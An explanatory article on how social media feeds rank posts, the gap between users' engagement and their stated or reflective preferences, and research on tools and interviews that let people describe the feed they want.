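# Reflective preference alignment tools for social media feeds

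## How feeds rank posts, and three kinds of preference

Reflective preference alignment tools are programs and settings that help people shape a social media feed around what they want from it after some thought. In most feeds, a ranking system predicts which posts each person will click, like or keep watching, and puts those at the top. People often engage with posts they don't want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter's ranking and found that users did not prefer the political tweets it selected for them. The tools are meant to narrow this gap between engagement and preference. Some offer sliders or filters, some take requests in ordinary language, and some show a short question while the person scrolls.

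Feeds once consisted mainly of posts from accounts a person had chosen to follow. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan traces the shift to feeds based largely on prediction. Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, and TikTok's main page now relies almost entirely on prediction.

Narayanan also explains why platforms chose to predict engagement. A company may want advertising revenue, or happy users who come back next month, but neither aim helps software decide which post to show one person right now. Engagement signals do help, because they are recorded actions, such as clicks, likes or seconds watched, that give the platform feedback on every post it shows. The choice of signal has visible effects. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, and clickbait thumbnails spread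 across the site. It then switched to expected watch time.

### Retrieval, then ranking

A large platform may hold billions of posts, too many to examine closely each time someone opens the app, so it builds the feed in two stages. Retrieval quickly picks a set of candidate posts. Ranking then scores and sorts them.

X (formerly Twitter) has published enough of its code to show both stages at work. According to X, its main feed draws candidates from accounts the viewer follows and from a global pool of other posts. To search the global pool, the software represents the viewer and each post as lists of numbers, then fetches the posts whose numbers match the viewer's well. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that walks through the code, puts the number of candidates at a few thousand. The ranking stage keeps 50 of them, more than the 35 that reach the screen, because a later check removes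 some posts.

Many tools change a feed by reranking, which means reordering posts that the platform has already selected. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) point out in *CTRL-Rec* that this may achieve little if the initial pool is too narrow. For example, reranking can't add science clips to a feed if the retrieval stage fetched none.

### How the score works

Carroll and colleagues also give the standard formula for the ranking stage. For a user *u* and a post (or "item") *i*:

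score(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(u, i)

Each *f* is a prediction about this user and this post, such as the probability that the user will like it. Each *w* is a weight that sets how much that prediction counts. The system multiplies each prediction by its weight and adds up the results. The post with the highest total goes first. Weights can be negative, so a high chance that the user will report a post pushes it down. Some terms are the same for every user, such as the likelihood that a post breaks the platform's rules.

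*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes an imaginary viewer, Alice, who wants to see more science facts and fewer video game clips, but finds the game clips so engaging that she keeps watching them. Suppose retrieval has fetched one clip of each kind. The table below scores them with four of the roughly sixty weights in X's code as of August 2026. The predictions for Alice are invented. The weights for likes, replies and viewing time come from JOPR, and the weight for "not interested" comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code.

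| Predicted action | Weight | Science clip | Adds | Game clip | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 10% | 0.050 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 2% | 0.100 |
| Seconds of viewing | 0.004 | 15 | 0.060 | 50 | 0.200 |
| Tap on "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.2% | −0.086 |
| **Score** | | | **0.167** | | **0.264** |

The game clip ranks higher because of viewing time, even though Alice is twice as likely to like the science clip and twice as likely to dismiss the game clip. If X set the weight on viewing time to zero, the science clip would rank higher, scoring 0.107 to the game clip's 0.064, with no change in Alice or her habits.

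As JOPR explains, each of these weights multiplies the predicted probability that this particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have taken it. People often misread this. Some users divided the −234 weight for a report by the 0.5 for a like and wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. The weight for reports has to be very large to affect the total because reports are so rare that their predicted probability is tiny.

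The sum is then adjusted to give the final score. X, for example, cuts the score of a second post by the same author to 62.5% of its original value, and cuts the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by a quarter.

### Who sets the weights

The platform sets the ranking weights, usually by running A/B tests. One random group of users gets the current feed, another gets a feed with different weights, and staff compare what the two groups do. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes this process from the inside, based on a day-long workshop whose participants included staff from seven large platforms. Companies care a great deal about retention, meaning whether people keep coming back. Participants thought that actions that take some effort or intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking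 a post, tend to matter more for retention than quick ones.

Companies typically test a change for only a week or two before deciding whether to launch it, and that can be too short. In one Facebook experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a random group of users got a feed with fewer penalties and bonuses for post quality. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. If Facebook had stopped the test at one month, it would have picked the worse feed even by its own standard.

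Longer tests do not fully solve the problem. Weights can be combined in too many ways to test them all, and each test needs many users and a lot of time. Companies can also estimate the weights from past data, but these estimates are biased because users differ in ways the data do not capture.

Platforms keep adjusting their weights, so any published set is a snapshot. Antipov's report for the Russian site SecurityLab, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), dates the release of X's working weights to 13 August 2026. By December, according to Mick, the weight on a like had gone from 0.5 to 0.708, and the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 to −55.72.

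The numbers used to rank posts reflect choices about what the feed is for. Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, argues that designers make hard trade-offs between active and passive use, narrow and broad appeal, new and familiar material, and recent and older posts. Users have little direct say in these choices. They influence the feed through their behaviour, buttons such as "not interested", and sometimes surveys. Staff from five of the seven platforms at the workshop reported using surveys about individual posts.

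Alice wants the order of posts to give her more science and fewer games. The standard formula has no term for this ranking goal unless someone adds one, as Carroll and colleagues do with a user's written request.

### What Alice does, what she says and what she wants

There are at least three ways to answer the question of what Alice prefers.

Her *revealed preference* is what her behaviour suggests she wants. She watches game clips to the end, which suggests she wants them. Her *stated preference* is what she says she wants when asked, which is more science and fewer games. Her *reflective preference* is what she wants from the feed after considering her goals, her values and how she has used it so far.

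Stated and reflective preferences are easy to confuse because people express both in words, but a person can answer a survey without thinking. If a survey popped up just after Alice watched a very funny game clip, she might ask for more of them. Thinking can also change what she asks for. In Barua and colleagues' example, Alice first asks for science facts, then looks at a summary of her recent feed, realises that she enjoys history too, and widens her request. They use "reflective preferences" to mean preferences that emerge as people go on considering what they want, so one questionnaire will not settle them for good.

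A system can log what Alice does and store what she says, but it cannot record her reflective preferences directly. At best, it can record what she says after some thought, and someone still has to judge whether she thought enough.

In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) made an early case for listening to users. Developers of recommender systems (software that suggests films, products or posts) had come to rely mainly on behaviour, and tended to ignore what people said when the two disagreed. Ekstrand and Willemsen accepted that there were good reasons for this, since behavioural data are plentiful and predict future behaviour very well. But they objected that the data cannot show whether people are satisfied with what they did. They cite a 2014 talk about Netflix, whose key measure was whether subscribers watched films. That measure cannot distinguish a person who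 gets value from the service from one who is addicted to it.

Ekstrand and Willemsen offer two possible explanations for why someone says one thing and does another. The person may not understand their own desires. If so, recommendations based on behaviour will turn out well. Or the person may be unhappy with their behaviour and want to change it, in which case the same recommendations will reinforce the habit. Alice's viewing history doesn't show which explanation fits her, so somebody has to ask her.

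Psychology's distinction between fast, impulsive decisions (System 1) and slow, deliberate ones (System 2) offers one account of how the conflict arises. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this distinction to build a mathematical model of feed use, in which every item has one value for System 1 and another for System 2. If an item appeals to System 1, the user moves on to the next item automatically, even if they would, on reflection, rather leave. A rise in engagement could therefore mean that the feed has become better by System 2's standard or that users are making more of their decisions impulsively, and these are hard to tell apart, even with a detailed A/B test. A platform could misread its users in this way even if its profits depended entirely on giving them what they want.

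An impulse can match what a person wants on reflection. Alice might decide, after careful thought, that she wants twenty minutes of silly clips at the end of the day.

### Feed drift and preference change

Suppose Alice says what she wants and the platform adjusts her feed to match. Barua and colleagues give two reasons why doing this once is not enough.

One is *feed drift*, the movement of a feed away from the user's stated preferences as the system keeps learning from behaviour. Alice still wants more science, but she watches game clips on evenings when she is tired. The system bases its next predictions partly on what she watched then, and game clips gradually return to her feed. On X, drift can begin before ranking because, as JOPR notes, recent activity also influences which posts the system retrieves as candidates. Science clips may stop appearing among those candidates.

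The other is *preference change*, a change in what Alice herself wants. After a month of physics clips, she might lose interest and take up history. Even if the feed followed her settings perfectly, they would no longer match what she wants.

If the feed has drifted, the system should hold to what Alice said and give less weight to what she does, but if her preferences have changed, it should stop holding to what she said. The two cases can look identical in the data, because in both Alice spends a lot of time on something she never asked for. She may have come to love the history clips and may regret the game clips, but she watches both to the end. The feed may even have helped create the new taste by showing her so much of one thing.

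A tool that can handle this has to repeat a cycle. It first helps Alice put her preferences into words or settings (elicitation), and the ranking then applies them. Someone or something has to detect when the feed and her preferences no longer match, and Alice then has to decide whether to correct the feed or revise what she asked for.

Most existing tools rely on users to notice problems with their feeds, and Barua and colleagues think this is a large part of why people stop using the tools. Someone absorbed in a stream of short videos rarely pauses to work out what is wrong with it, and a settings page outside the feed is easy to forget. Barua and colleagues' system, a browser extension for YouTube's short videos, puts brief questions and reminders into the feed itself. But people mostly open these apps on a break or a commute, when they want something that takes little effort, and too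 many questions would spoil it.

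## How far people's behaviour departs from what they say they want

Several research teams have looked for Alice's problem in real people and found it. The gap between what people say they want and what they do is often smaller than public complaints about social media suggest, and its causes are still in dispute.

### One minute of scrolling and ten coins

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24 who got news from social media. Each participant had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Half the posts came from low-quality sources, such as conspiracy sites and highly partisan pages, and half from high-quality ones, such as fact-checkers and science journals. Participants then saw eight new posts of the same types and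 divided ten coins among them, giving more coins to the kinds of post they wanted in an ideal feed. Their reactions measured revealed preference, and their coins measured stated preference.

Participants gave significantly more coins to the high-quality sources but did not engage with them more than with the others. One participant described liking a single conspiracy post and then getting a flood of similar ones.

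Kim and colleagues also interviewed 20 participants for about an hour each. Each interviewee picked one of three fictional young people, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative, and built a feed for that person out of 15 posts. The researchers compared these feeds with an engagement ranking, which put the posts that had drawn the most reactions on Facebook at the top. The interviewees' feeds resembled this ranking less than random feeds did (t = −2.819, p = 0.01), by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = −0.669). On the whole, then, the interviewees pushed down the posts that had drawn the most reactions.

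Kim and colleagues interviewed only people who had this gap, so the study cannot show how common it is. To qualify, participants had to engage with low-quality news in the mock feed and then give that kind of content one coin or none. Only four of the 38 otherwise eligible people did not qualify, but 38 young people from one paid survey site are a poor sample of the wider population.

The exclusion also weakens the coin result. That result comes from the final 20, whom the researchers had selected because their coins and reactions disagreed, so some mismatch was bound to appear. The feed result has a different weakness. It compares what young people thought a fictional person should see with what a crowd on Facebook had reacted to, and neither is one person's preference about their own feed.

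Four of the 20 interviewees built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, because they imagined themselves as a company trying to keep people on its site. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable and ended up choosing attention-grabbing posts.

### What Twitter users thought of their own feeds

In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension for a study by Milli and colleagues. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter, answering yes (scored as 1), indifferent (0) or no (−1).

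Milli and colleagues report in their supplement that the tweets Twitter's ranking picked averaged 0.526 on this scale and the newest tweets averaged 0.507, a difference of just 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, the ranking did worse than showing the newest ones, averaging 0.465 against 0.519, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations.

All four averages are about halfway between "indifferent" and "yes", so people did not generally dislike what Twitter showed them. Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the newest-first one, but by users' own account the ranking made almost no difference overall. They rated its selection of political tweets as worse than the newest-first feed's, and the political tweets it picked were also much angrier.

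Milli and colleagues then tried a third ordering, which kept the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of roughly 20. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same.

This audit compared feeds but did not record what each participant clicked. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied both feeds and clicks in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In autumn 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X and asked about their personal values, using a list of 19 values, such as caring, tradition and protecting nature, that psychologists have tested across cultures. A language model then labelled the values expressed by posts in each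 person's feed.

The researchers correlated each person's ordering of the values with the ordering in the posts. A score of 1 means the two orderings match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Posts from accounts that people followed scored 0.302, so people tend to follow accounts that share their values. But when X chose which of those posts to promote, the values it favoured scored −0.150. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041), and in a repeat of the study the Republican score was slightly positive.

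These correlations are modest, and people do not necessarily want to see posts about everything they value. Someone may care deeply about nature and still not always want to read about it.

### Recommending what people would like to want

An earlier experiment, reported in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023), tested what happens when a recommender follows people's ideals. The researchers first showed 898 people 52 posts about news articles and asked how much they "ACTUALLY" wanted to read each article and how much they would "IDEALLY" want to. They then trained models on the answers to predict both kinds of preference for a new person.

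In the main experiment, 6,488 new people rated 42 of the posts, and the software then recommended one of the ten remaining articles. Depending on the group, it picked the article it predicted the person would actually want most, the one it predicted they would ideally want most, or one at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the "actual" and "ideal" software would pick different articles. For example, the "ideal" software was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the "actual" software was more likely to recommend a celebrity-style paternity scandal.

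| Outcome | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Everyone had to read the recommended article, even people who would have turned it down, so that the later ratings would not come only from people who already found it appealing. The benefits of the "ideal" recommendations did not depend on whether people would have chosen to read the article.

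Both kinds of preference in this experiment are stated preferences. "Actual" preferences are what people said they felt like reading, although their clicks suggest that they were mostly telling the truth. The researchers chose the ten articles partly because people's two answers about them differed widely, so the gap for an ordinary article is probably smaller. Each person read only one article and paid nothing, so the 0.18-point rise in willingness to use the service again does not show that people would stick with a feed like this for months.

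### Impulsive choices

The most common explanation for the gap is that people scroll on impulse. Lerman (2026) builds a broader theory on this idea in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*. Lerman uses "functional misalignment" to mean a mismatch between what a system learns to do, which is predict behaviour, and the human goals those predictions are meant to serve.

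Lerman's theory has three steps. First, quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict. A system that learns to predict behaviour therefore learns mostly about quick reactions. Second, the system shows people more of whatever drew those reactions, then trains on their responses to the new posts. Third, when this happens to millions of people, it can produce effects that nobody chose, such as political polarisation. Lerman offers no new data, so the theory depends on the strength of the experiments behind each step.

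Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested how rushing affects people's choices. Participants chose between films recommended by strangers. The researchers randomly gave each stranger a name that suggested either the participant's own social group or a different one, and made some participants, picked at random, choose in a rush. People favoured films recommended by their own group, and more strongly when rushed. A recommender trained on the rushed choices was also more biased than one trained on the unrushed choices.

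Agan and colleagues describe this with a simple model of whether someone engages with an item:

Pr(engage) = logit⁻¹(u × (1 − b × g))

Here *u* is how much the person would value the item, and *g* is 1 if the item comes from another group and 0 if it comes from their own. The bias *b* is larger when people choose quickly. The function logit⁻¹ turns the result into a probability. For example, using invented values for *b*, a person who would value two items equally (*u* = 1) engages with the one from their own group 73% of the time. They engage with the one from the other group 71% of the time when they choose slowly (*b* = 0.1) and 62% when they choose quickly (*b* = 0.5). A system that uses only engagement data will rate the second item as less valuable to them.

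This is the firmest evidence for the impulsive explanation. People were randomly assigned to hurry, so the hurry must have caused the extra bias. The result does not depend on honest survey answers, because it compares choices with other choices. However, it concerns bias between social groups, and people may not be drawn to game clips in quite the same way.

### Actions that mean something else

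A platform can also misread deliberate behaviour. Epstein and colleagues looked at what some of their participants did on X in the day after the feeds were collected. Likes and reposts fitted people's stated values fairly well, with correlations of 0.25 for Democrats and 0.22 for Republicans for likes, and 0.41 and 0.28 for reposts. Replies had almost no correlation with stated values, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans.

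People often reply to a post because they disagree with it. In the ranking code that Twitter released in 2023, a predicted reply had up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a ranking system treats arguments as a sign of interest, it will show people more posts they disagree with, and their replies will seem to confirm that it was right. In that case, much of the gap between what people do and what they say they want would come from the platform's choice of engagement signals, and the platform could narrow it by changing those signals, without asking users anything.

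This evidence is thin, however. It covers 961 actions by 149 people, and only 6.8% of the actions (about 65) were replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs an experimental test.

Behaviour also depends on what people see first. Lerman cites MusicLab, an experiment in which people listened to unknown songs on a site that ranked them by earlier downloads. Songs that got a few early downloads moved up the list, so more people noticed and downloaded them. When the researchers ran identical versions of the site side by side, different songs became hits, and a song's quality poorly predicted its popularity. Clicks on the top post in a feed may similarly depend a lot on the post's position.

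### Can people's answers be trusted?

The explanations so far assume that people mean what they say. But Alice might ask for science only because it sounds better than game clips. If people do this, part of the gap between what they say they want and what they do would come from misreporting what they want.

Kim and colleagues tried to avoid such socially desirable answers by not labelling any posts as low-quality and by having interviewees build a feed for somebody else, which should make it easier to admit to unflattering tastes. But the feed was for a young person, so interviewees may have thought about what is good for young people. Eleven of the 20 interviewees mentioned accuracy or trustworthiness, and only five mentioned entertainment.

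Agan and colleagues ran a better test, using Facebook. They asked users how much they wanted to see particular posts and compared the answers with how Facebook's News Feed had ranked those posts. Among posts that users equally wanted to see, the feed ranked those by friends of another race lower. They repeated the exercise with "People You May Know", Facebook's list of suggested friends, and detected no bias. They found the same pattern in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims.

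If users had been exaggerating their interest in other groups to look good, a bias should have appeared in suggested friends as well as in posts. Impulsive choice fits the pattern better, because people scroll past posts without much thought but usually think before adding a friend. The two Facebook systems differ in other ways too, so this comparison is less conclusive than the film experiment.

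The Twitter ratings are another hint that people were being honest. Participants gave lower ratings to tweets from the other political side and tolerated hostility towards that side. Someone trying to impress a researcher would probably have asked for more balance.

The question may also have been too vague. Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted "tweets like" the one on the screen, and a person who said no might have objected to its topic, its tone or its author. Kim and colleagues instead asked interviewees what an ideal feed should contain. The interviewees' feeds mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement ranking did, whereas the feed that Milli and colleagues built from people's ratings cut out political opponents. The studies also used different samples and posts, but people can plausibly want balance in principle and still reject most of the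 opposing posts they are shown.

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the method of asking matters. Participants either described what they wanted in an interview or set out their preferences manually in a structured format, then compared the resulting feed with a baseline. Among those interviewed, 48% preferred the new feed and 29% preferred the baseline. Among those who used the structured format, 33% preferred the new feed and 28% preferred the baseline, a difference that could easily be chance. A feed can therefore disappoint people who were sincere and showed no lack of self-control, because the system got a poor account of what they wanted.

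Lastly, people can ask for something without giving anything up to get it. Alice can easily ask for more science, but watching it takes time she could have spent on games. Kim and colleagues' study made people weigh such trade-offs, since each coin they spent on science left one fewer for gossip, but nobody had to use the feed they chose. Khambatta and colleagues asked people to choose between the recommended article and one picked at random from the same ten, and 60% of those with an "ideal" recommendation turned it down.

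In an experiment reported in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026), people could pay for an algorithm that gave them better recommendations. They were willing to pay something, but each extra dollar of estimated benefit raised their offer by only about 15 cents. Schleef attributes this to people underestimating how much they stood to gain. A low offer may therefore mean that someone has not seen what a better feed would do for them, rather than that they care little about better recommendations.

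The hardest of these doubts to rule out is that people may ask for a feed they wouldn't sacrifice much to get. None of the studies made people give up much for the feed they had asked for.

### When behaviour is the better guide

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say. Milli and colleagues note that stated preferences may not predict behaviour, and that people may tailor their answers to whoever is asking. There are also reasons to rely on behaviour even when people answer honestly.

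People may not know what they want until they see it, since nobody can ask for a hobby they have never heard of. One of Kim and colleagues' interviewees thought that many users have no strong preferences about their feeds, and another pointed out that a person's political mood can change from day to day. People can also know what they want in general but be bad at picking it out, as with the two interviewees who could not tell reliable sources from unreliable ones.

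Enjoyment also counts. In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, people enjoyed articles matched to their actual preferences more than those matched to their ideal preferences. If Alice opens the app to relax after work, a feed that follows her ideals could give her a worse evening.

Considered preferences can also be worse for other people than impulsive ones. Agan and colleagues found that reflection reduces people's favouritism towards their own race or religion. But on Twitter, ranking by stated preference increased the share of posts from the reader's own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that this preference may be partly deliberate. If so, asking people to reflect will not necessarily make their feeds more politically diverse.

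The case for using stated preferences is that following people's behaviour leaves them stuck with their mistakes. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a related dilemma in behavioural economics. Leaving people alone respects their differences but doesn't correct their errors. Nudging everyone towards the same "better" choice addresses the errors but assumes that one choice suits everybody. The paper proposes software that helps each person work out what they want on reflection, which is also the aim of reflective preference tools.

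Asking people afterwards doesn't fully settle the argument. Readers in Khambatta and colleagues' study thought their time was better spent on the "ideal" articles but had more fun with the "actual" ones. Someone has to decide which matters more, and Alice might reasonably answer differently on a weekday morning than on a Friday night.

A feed can use both stated preferences and engagement, and Milli and colleagues expect the first to complement the second, not replace it. The audits suggest trusting follows and reposts more than replies, because they match people's stated values much better. Following and reposting also usually take more thought than watching the next clip. If Alice follows three astronomers and then spends the evening on game clips, the follows are probably better evidence of what she wants from her feed.

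## Asking people what they want before the feed is built

People can be honest about what they want from a feed and still describe it badly. When Alice asks for more science and fewer games, she leaves open most of the decisions about which posts to show her. She hasn't said whether a press release about a new drug counts as science, or what to do with a clip about the physics of a video game, which is about both science and games.

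People want custom feeds, but when they try to describe one, they fail to foresee the choices that will make it good or bad. Popowski, Wu and colleagues call this the *articulation gap* in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*. Someone who asks for light humour, for example, rarely says how much sarcasm is too much.

Part of the problem is that people fixate on topics. Existing platforms mostly let them search by topic or block keywords, so people describe a new feed in the same terms and leave out what it is for and how they want to feel while reading it. Popowski and colleagues also cite two findings from psychology. People tend to plan for the best case, so they list what they hope to see and forget to exclude what might spoil it. They tend to believe they understand something in detail until they have to explain it step by step.

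Software then has to interpret the little they wrote. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who says they enjoy reading tennis articles. That person might follow professional tournaments or want to improve their own serve, and each interest calls for different articles.

### Labels, rules, descriptions and questions

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways for people to tell software what they want. The 37 participants, none of them programmers, built personal filters to remove unwanted comments from political YouTube videos. Each participant first labelled 100 comments by hand, which gave the researchers an answer key. They then had up to 15 minutes with each method: labelling examples for a model to learn from, writing rules, and describing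 what they wanted to a language model.

Descriptions generally produced better filters in less time. The filters were better mainly because they caught more of the unwanted comments. But people did not always find descriptions the easiest method. They preferred labelling when they could recognise an unwanted comment but not define what made it unwanted, and they preferred rules for blocking a specific topic or event. With every method, they struggled to improve on their first attempt, and filters based on descriptions often stopped improving within five minutes.

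The software can also ask questions. Li and colleagues tested this with 388 people across three tasks, one of which was predicting which online articles a person would want to read. GPT-4 questioned participants for five minutes. Depending on the group, it asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or made up sample items for people to judge. Other groups wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, in the article task, labelled real articles. The questioning often led to better predictions than the paragraphs or labels. Participants also found that it took less effort, and it raised considerations they had not thought of.

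Li and colleagues describe the aim of all these methods as making the following total as small as possible:

α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

Here *s* is whatever the person tells the system, and *C* is the time and effort this takes. The person's real judgement of each item is *f*, the system's prediction of that judgement is *f̂(s)*, and *A* is the average gap between the two. The weights α and β set how much effort matters compared with accuracy. Alice could get very accurate predictions by labelling thousands of clips, but she would give up long before the end. An interview is useful if a few good questions make the predictions nearly as accurate.

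In the formula, *f* is fixed, but Alice may not have complete preferences before anyone asks about them, and the questions may change the ones she has.

### How a feed interview works

Popowski and colleagues built an interviewer for whole feeds, using the language model GPT-5. The user first writes a short description of the feed they want. The interviewer then asks one question at a time, usually with a few example answers. Each question should be answerable in a sentence or two.

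The interview starts with *purpose*, meaning what the user wants to get out of the feed and how they want to feel while reading it. This comes first so that people don't think only about topics. The interviewer then asks about *relevance*, meaning which subjects belong in the feed, which related subjects might be welcome and which would be annoying. When one participant asked for news about "my community", the interviewer asked which region that meant, and the participant said northeast Ohio. The last stage is *quality*, which covers everything else about a post, such as its tone or level of detail. For example, a fan of the Buffalo Bills and the Seattle Mariners had to choose between strictly factual updates and ones with some excitement.

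After each answer, the user rates the preference they just expressed as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. The sports fan rated factual wording as essential. The language model then uses a separate prompt to check whether the conversation has met the current stage's goals. If an answer is missing or vague, the interviewer asks another question. It moves on once the answers are complete, or if the user wants to proceed or keeps saying they have no preference. The designers aimed for two or three questions per stage.

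Similarly, librarians have long treated a reader's first request as a rough draft and asked questions until they understood what the reader needed.

At the end, the interviewer asks whether the user has anything to add, and the language model turns the whole conversation into a rubric, a written list of the kinds of post that do or do not match the preference. The rubric describes the posts that should get a high score (0.8 to 1.0), each of several lower scores, or zero, and lists faults that should lower a post's score. The user can correct the rubric before the software builds the feed. The software then discards irrelevant posts in a first pass and scores the rest in a second.

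The table below compares one participant's own request, which was two sentences long, with the rubric that came out of their interview.

| | Own description | After the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Unbiased news | US news, plus foreign events that clearly affect the US |
| Sources | Reliable and well sourced | A link to a reputable source, with points off if it is missing |
| Tone | Not mentioned | Calm, with no clickbait or words in capitals |
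| Detail | Not mentioned | A short summary with some background and one or two key facts |
| Keep out | Fake or misleading stories | Also rumours presented as fact, and pure opinion |

Most of the additions spell out what "unbiased" and "reliable" might mean, but the focus on the US is new. The participant may have volunteered it or picked it from the interviewer's examples.

### What 400 people thought of their feeds

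Popowski and colleagues tested the interview on 400 Americans who used X. Every participant first wrote a short description of a feed they might enjoy. Half then did the interview, while the other half wrote a second description, following written guidance to consider the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel and what to avoid. The researchers needed this comparison group because people might write a better description on a second attempt even without an interviewer.

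The software built two feeds for each person, one from the first description and one from the second attempt. The posts came from Bluesky, a social network similar to X that lets outsiders build feeds. Participants saw their two feeds side by side in random order, rated the top 20 posts in each and said which feed they preferred.

More people preferred the interview feed (48%) than the feed from their own short description (29%), and 23% were neutral. The written guidance brought no significant gain, and 37% of the people who got it had no preference between their two feeds. Many who got the guidance changed their description so little that the two feeds shared many posts.

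Ratings of individual posts showed a similar pattern. People liked 56% of the posts in their interview feed and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in their first feed. In a feed of 20 posts, that is about one more liked post and one fewer disliked post. Written guidance again made no reliable difference.

The interview took longer than writing with guidance, but people did not find it harder. On a standard workload questionnaire, scored from 0 to 20, the two groups reported similar mental demand and effort. Those who did the interview felt slightly less frustrated (3.4 against 4.0), less rushed (2.8 against 3.9) and more successful (17.1 against 15.1). A few of them complained that the interviewer was slow to reply. Some people who wrote with guidance said they did not know what to write or worried about getting it wrong.

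Nearly three in ten people still preferred the feed built from their own few lines. Many of them found the interview feed too narrow or repetitive. Others got posts they didn't want because the pool had too few posts that matched the rubric. One participant wanted Star Wars posts and said so in both descriptions, but the interview feed contained fewer of them. With few Star Wars posts available, the extra preferences probably diluted the main one.

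This problem was worse in an earlier version of the system. In a study of 102 people, 40% preferred the interview feed and 38% preferred the feed from their own description, even though participants rated the individual posts in the interview feed more highly. The researchers then added the importance ratings and rewrote the interviewer's instructions to discourage very narrow requests. The later result was better, but because they made several changes at once, it is unclear how much the importance ratings helped.

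The main experiment drew on a fixed pool of 20,000 posts, far fewer than Bluesky has. A larger pool would probably help the interview feeds most, since they were the most demanding. The system also scored each post separately, so it couldn't follow a request for variety or for a balance between topics. People may have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had put more work into it. The whole test took place in one sitting of about 40 minutes, so people never used either feed for a second day, by which time a very specific request might have lost its appeal.

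### Asking about examples

People often find it easier to react to something concrete than to describe what they want. *Mapping the Design Space of Teachable Social Media Feed Experiences* (Feng, Koo et al., 2024) asked 24 users of Instagram, Mastodon, TikTok and Twitter to bring screenshots of ten posts from their own feeds. Participants sorted the posts by how much they wanted to see them and explained each choice by naming a feature of the post, such as its author, and saying why it mattered, such as knowing the author in person.

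They gave 411 of these explanations, with reasons that a like does not record. Many concerned who had posted something, and some depended on facts that a platform could not learn from the post, such as an offline friendship. The same feature could count for or against a post. Some people liked short posts because they were easy to take in, while one TikTok user thought longer videos were more likely to contain something interesting.

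Feng and colleagues wanted people to be able to teach a feed as they would teach a student. They borrowed a three-step cycle from research on machine teaching. The user plans what to teach and gathers examples, explains what matters in each one, and reviews the system's predictions about new posts and corrects its mistakes. They proposed three feed designs based on this idea but did not test a working system in this study.

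In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) present a system with a similar cycle, though not for feeds. The system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, helps a person work out what they mean by a value such as "respectful", then trains software to judge behaviour by that person's standard. In their first study, the behaviour came from a simple computer game in which characters pick apples on a grid of four orchards, each with its own owner.

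The system begins with a *preference construction loop*. It sorts recordings of the game into groups of similar behaviour and shows the user a typical one from each group. The user says whether the character acted respectfully and why. A language model then suggests what the user's answers might depend on and other things to consider. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) gives an example from an earlier version. The system suggests that the user may care whether the character stays in its own orchard, then prompts them to consider whether it also matters if the character picks up rubbish or steals apples. If this changes the user's mind, they can judge the same recordings again.

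Once the user's definition has settled, an *uncertainty reduction loop* begins. For each new recording, the language model estimates the probability that the user would call the behaviour respectful (*p₁*) or disrespectful (*p₀*). Its uncertainty is:

U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|

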